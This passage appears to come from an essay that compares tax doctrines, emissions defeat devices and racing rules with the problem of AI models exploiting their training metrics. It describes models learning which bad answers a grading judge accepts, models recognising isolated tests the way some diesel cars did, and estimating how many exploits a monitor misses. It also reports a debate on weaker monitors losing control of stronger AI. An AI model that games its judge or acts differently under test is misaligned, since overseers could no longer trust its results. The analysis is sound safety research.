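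American judges have disagreed about how far such doctrines should go. *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law* (Choi, 2019) describes tests that weigh many facts about a taxpayer's case but are supposed to ignore the tax statute. Some judges consider the statute anyway, which produces inconsistent rulings. *Textualism Without Tax Shelters* (Nielsen, 2021) reports that judges who give priority to a law's wording increasingly reject or limit these doctrines, because taxpayers need to be able to rely on what the law says. This concern is a version of the yardstick of blocked legitimate work. In 2010, Congress wrote one of the doctrines into statute without clearly identifying when it applies.

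Emissions law shows the risk of relying on purpose alone. Regulators struggled to enforce the ban on defeat devices because it depended on what a piece of software was for. A standard like this can cover exploits that nobody has foreseen, but a rule backed by a good measurement, such as the road test's limit, is much easier to enforce.

### What changes with AI

Courts work too slowly for most AI systems. Agents that run 10,000 times a day would complete about 55 million runs in the 15 years between the Canadian deal and the ruling. A developer who wants a standard for AI therefore needs another AI system to apply it, at least in routine cases.

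The judge that grades a model's answers is itself a proxy. A tax adviser may see a few dozen relevant rulings in a career, while a model in training can receive thousands of verdicts a day and learn which bad answers the judge accepts. Firms can also lose money and reputation, and their managers can go to prison, while a model in training faces only a lower reward.

A judge may eventually understand less than the system it is judging. In a comment under his 2019 essay, Christiano wrote that relying on a weaker AI to catch early signs of tampering would stop working at some point, but probably quite late, and that he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that partial control would not last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to improve the next system and reverse earlier damage, while people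 who could no longer reverse the damage would go on to lose nearly all control.

Other differences help the designer. Volkswagen had to recall millions of cars that people already owned, but a developer that controls its own servers can retrain a model once and replace every copy. It can't take back a model whose files it has published. Taxpayers need to be able to rely on the law, but training has no close equivalent, because changing the standard overnight does a model no injustice. Users may still lose work if the new standard blocks something legitimate.

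Developers can also run a model through the same situation thousands of times, changing one thing at a time, whereas regulators could never rerun Volkswagen's decision with a different penalty. Such tests help developers estimate how many exploits their monitor misses. If a developer plants 50 exploits that a model is known to use, and the monitor catches 30 of them in use, it catches about 60 percent. If it has also caught 90 exploits that nobody planted, the total number of unplanted exploits is probably about 150. This estimate is too low if unplanted exploits are harder to notice than planted ones, which seems likely when the model is more capable than the people who planted them.

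An AI developer can also copy the optimizer. The FIA had to recruit engineers from racing teams to learn how they think, and it could never hire all of them. An AI developer can use its newest model to look for ways to exploit its metric and to judge every run, whereas tax authorities audit only a small share of returns.

A model may recognize an isolated test, as some diesel cars recognized laboratory emissions tests. Developers can imitate the European road test by checking samples of real use, within the limits that users' privacy allows. But checking a model's work usually requires a judge who understands the task, whereas a portable instrument can measure NOx without any information about the engine.
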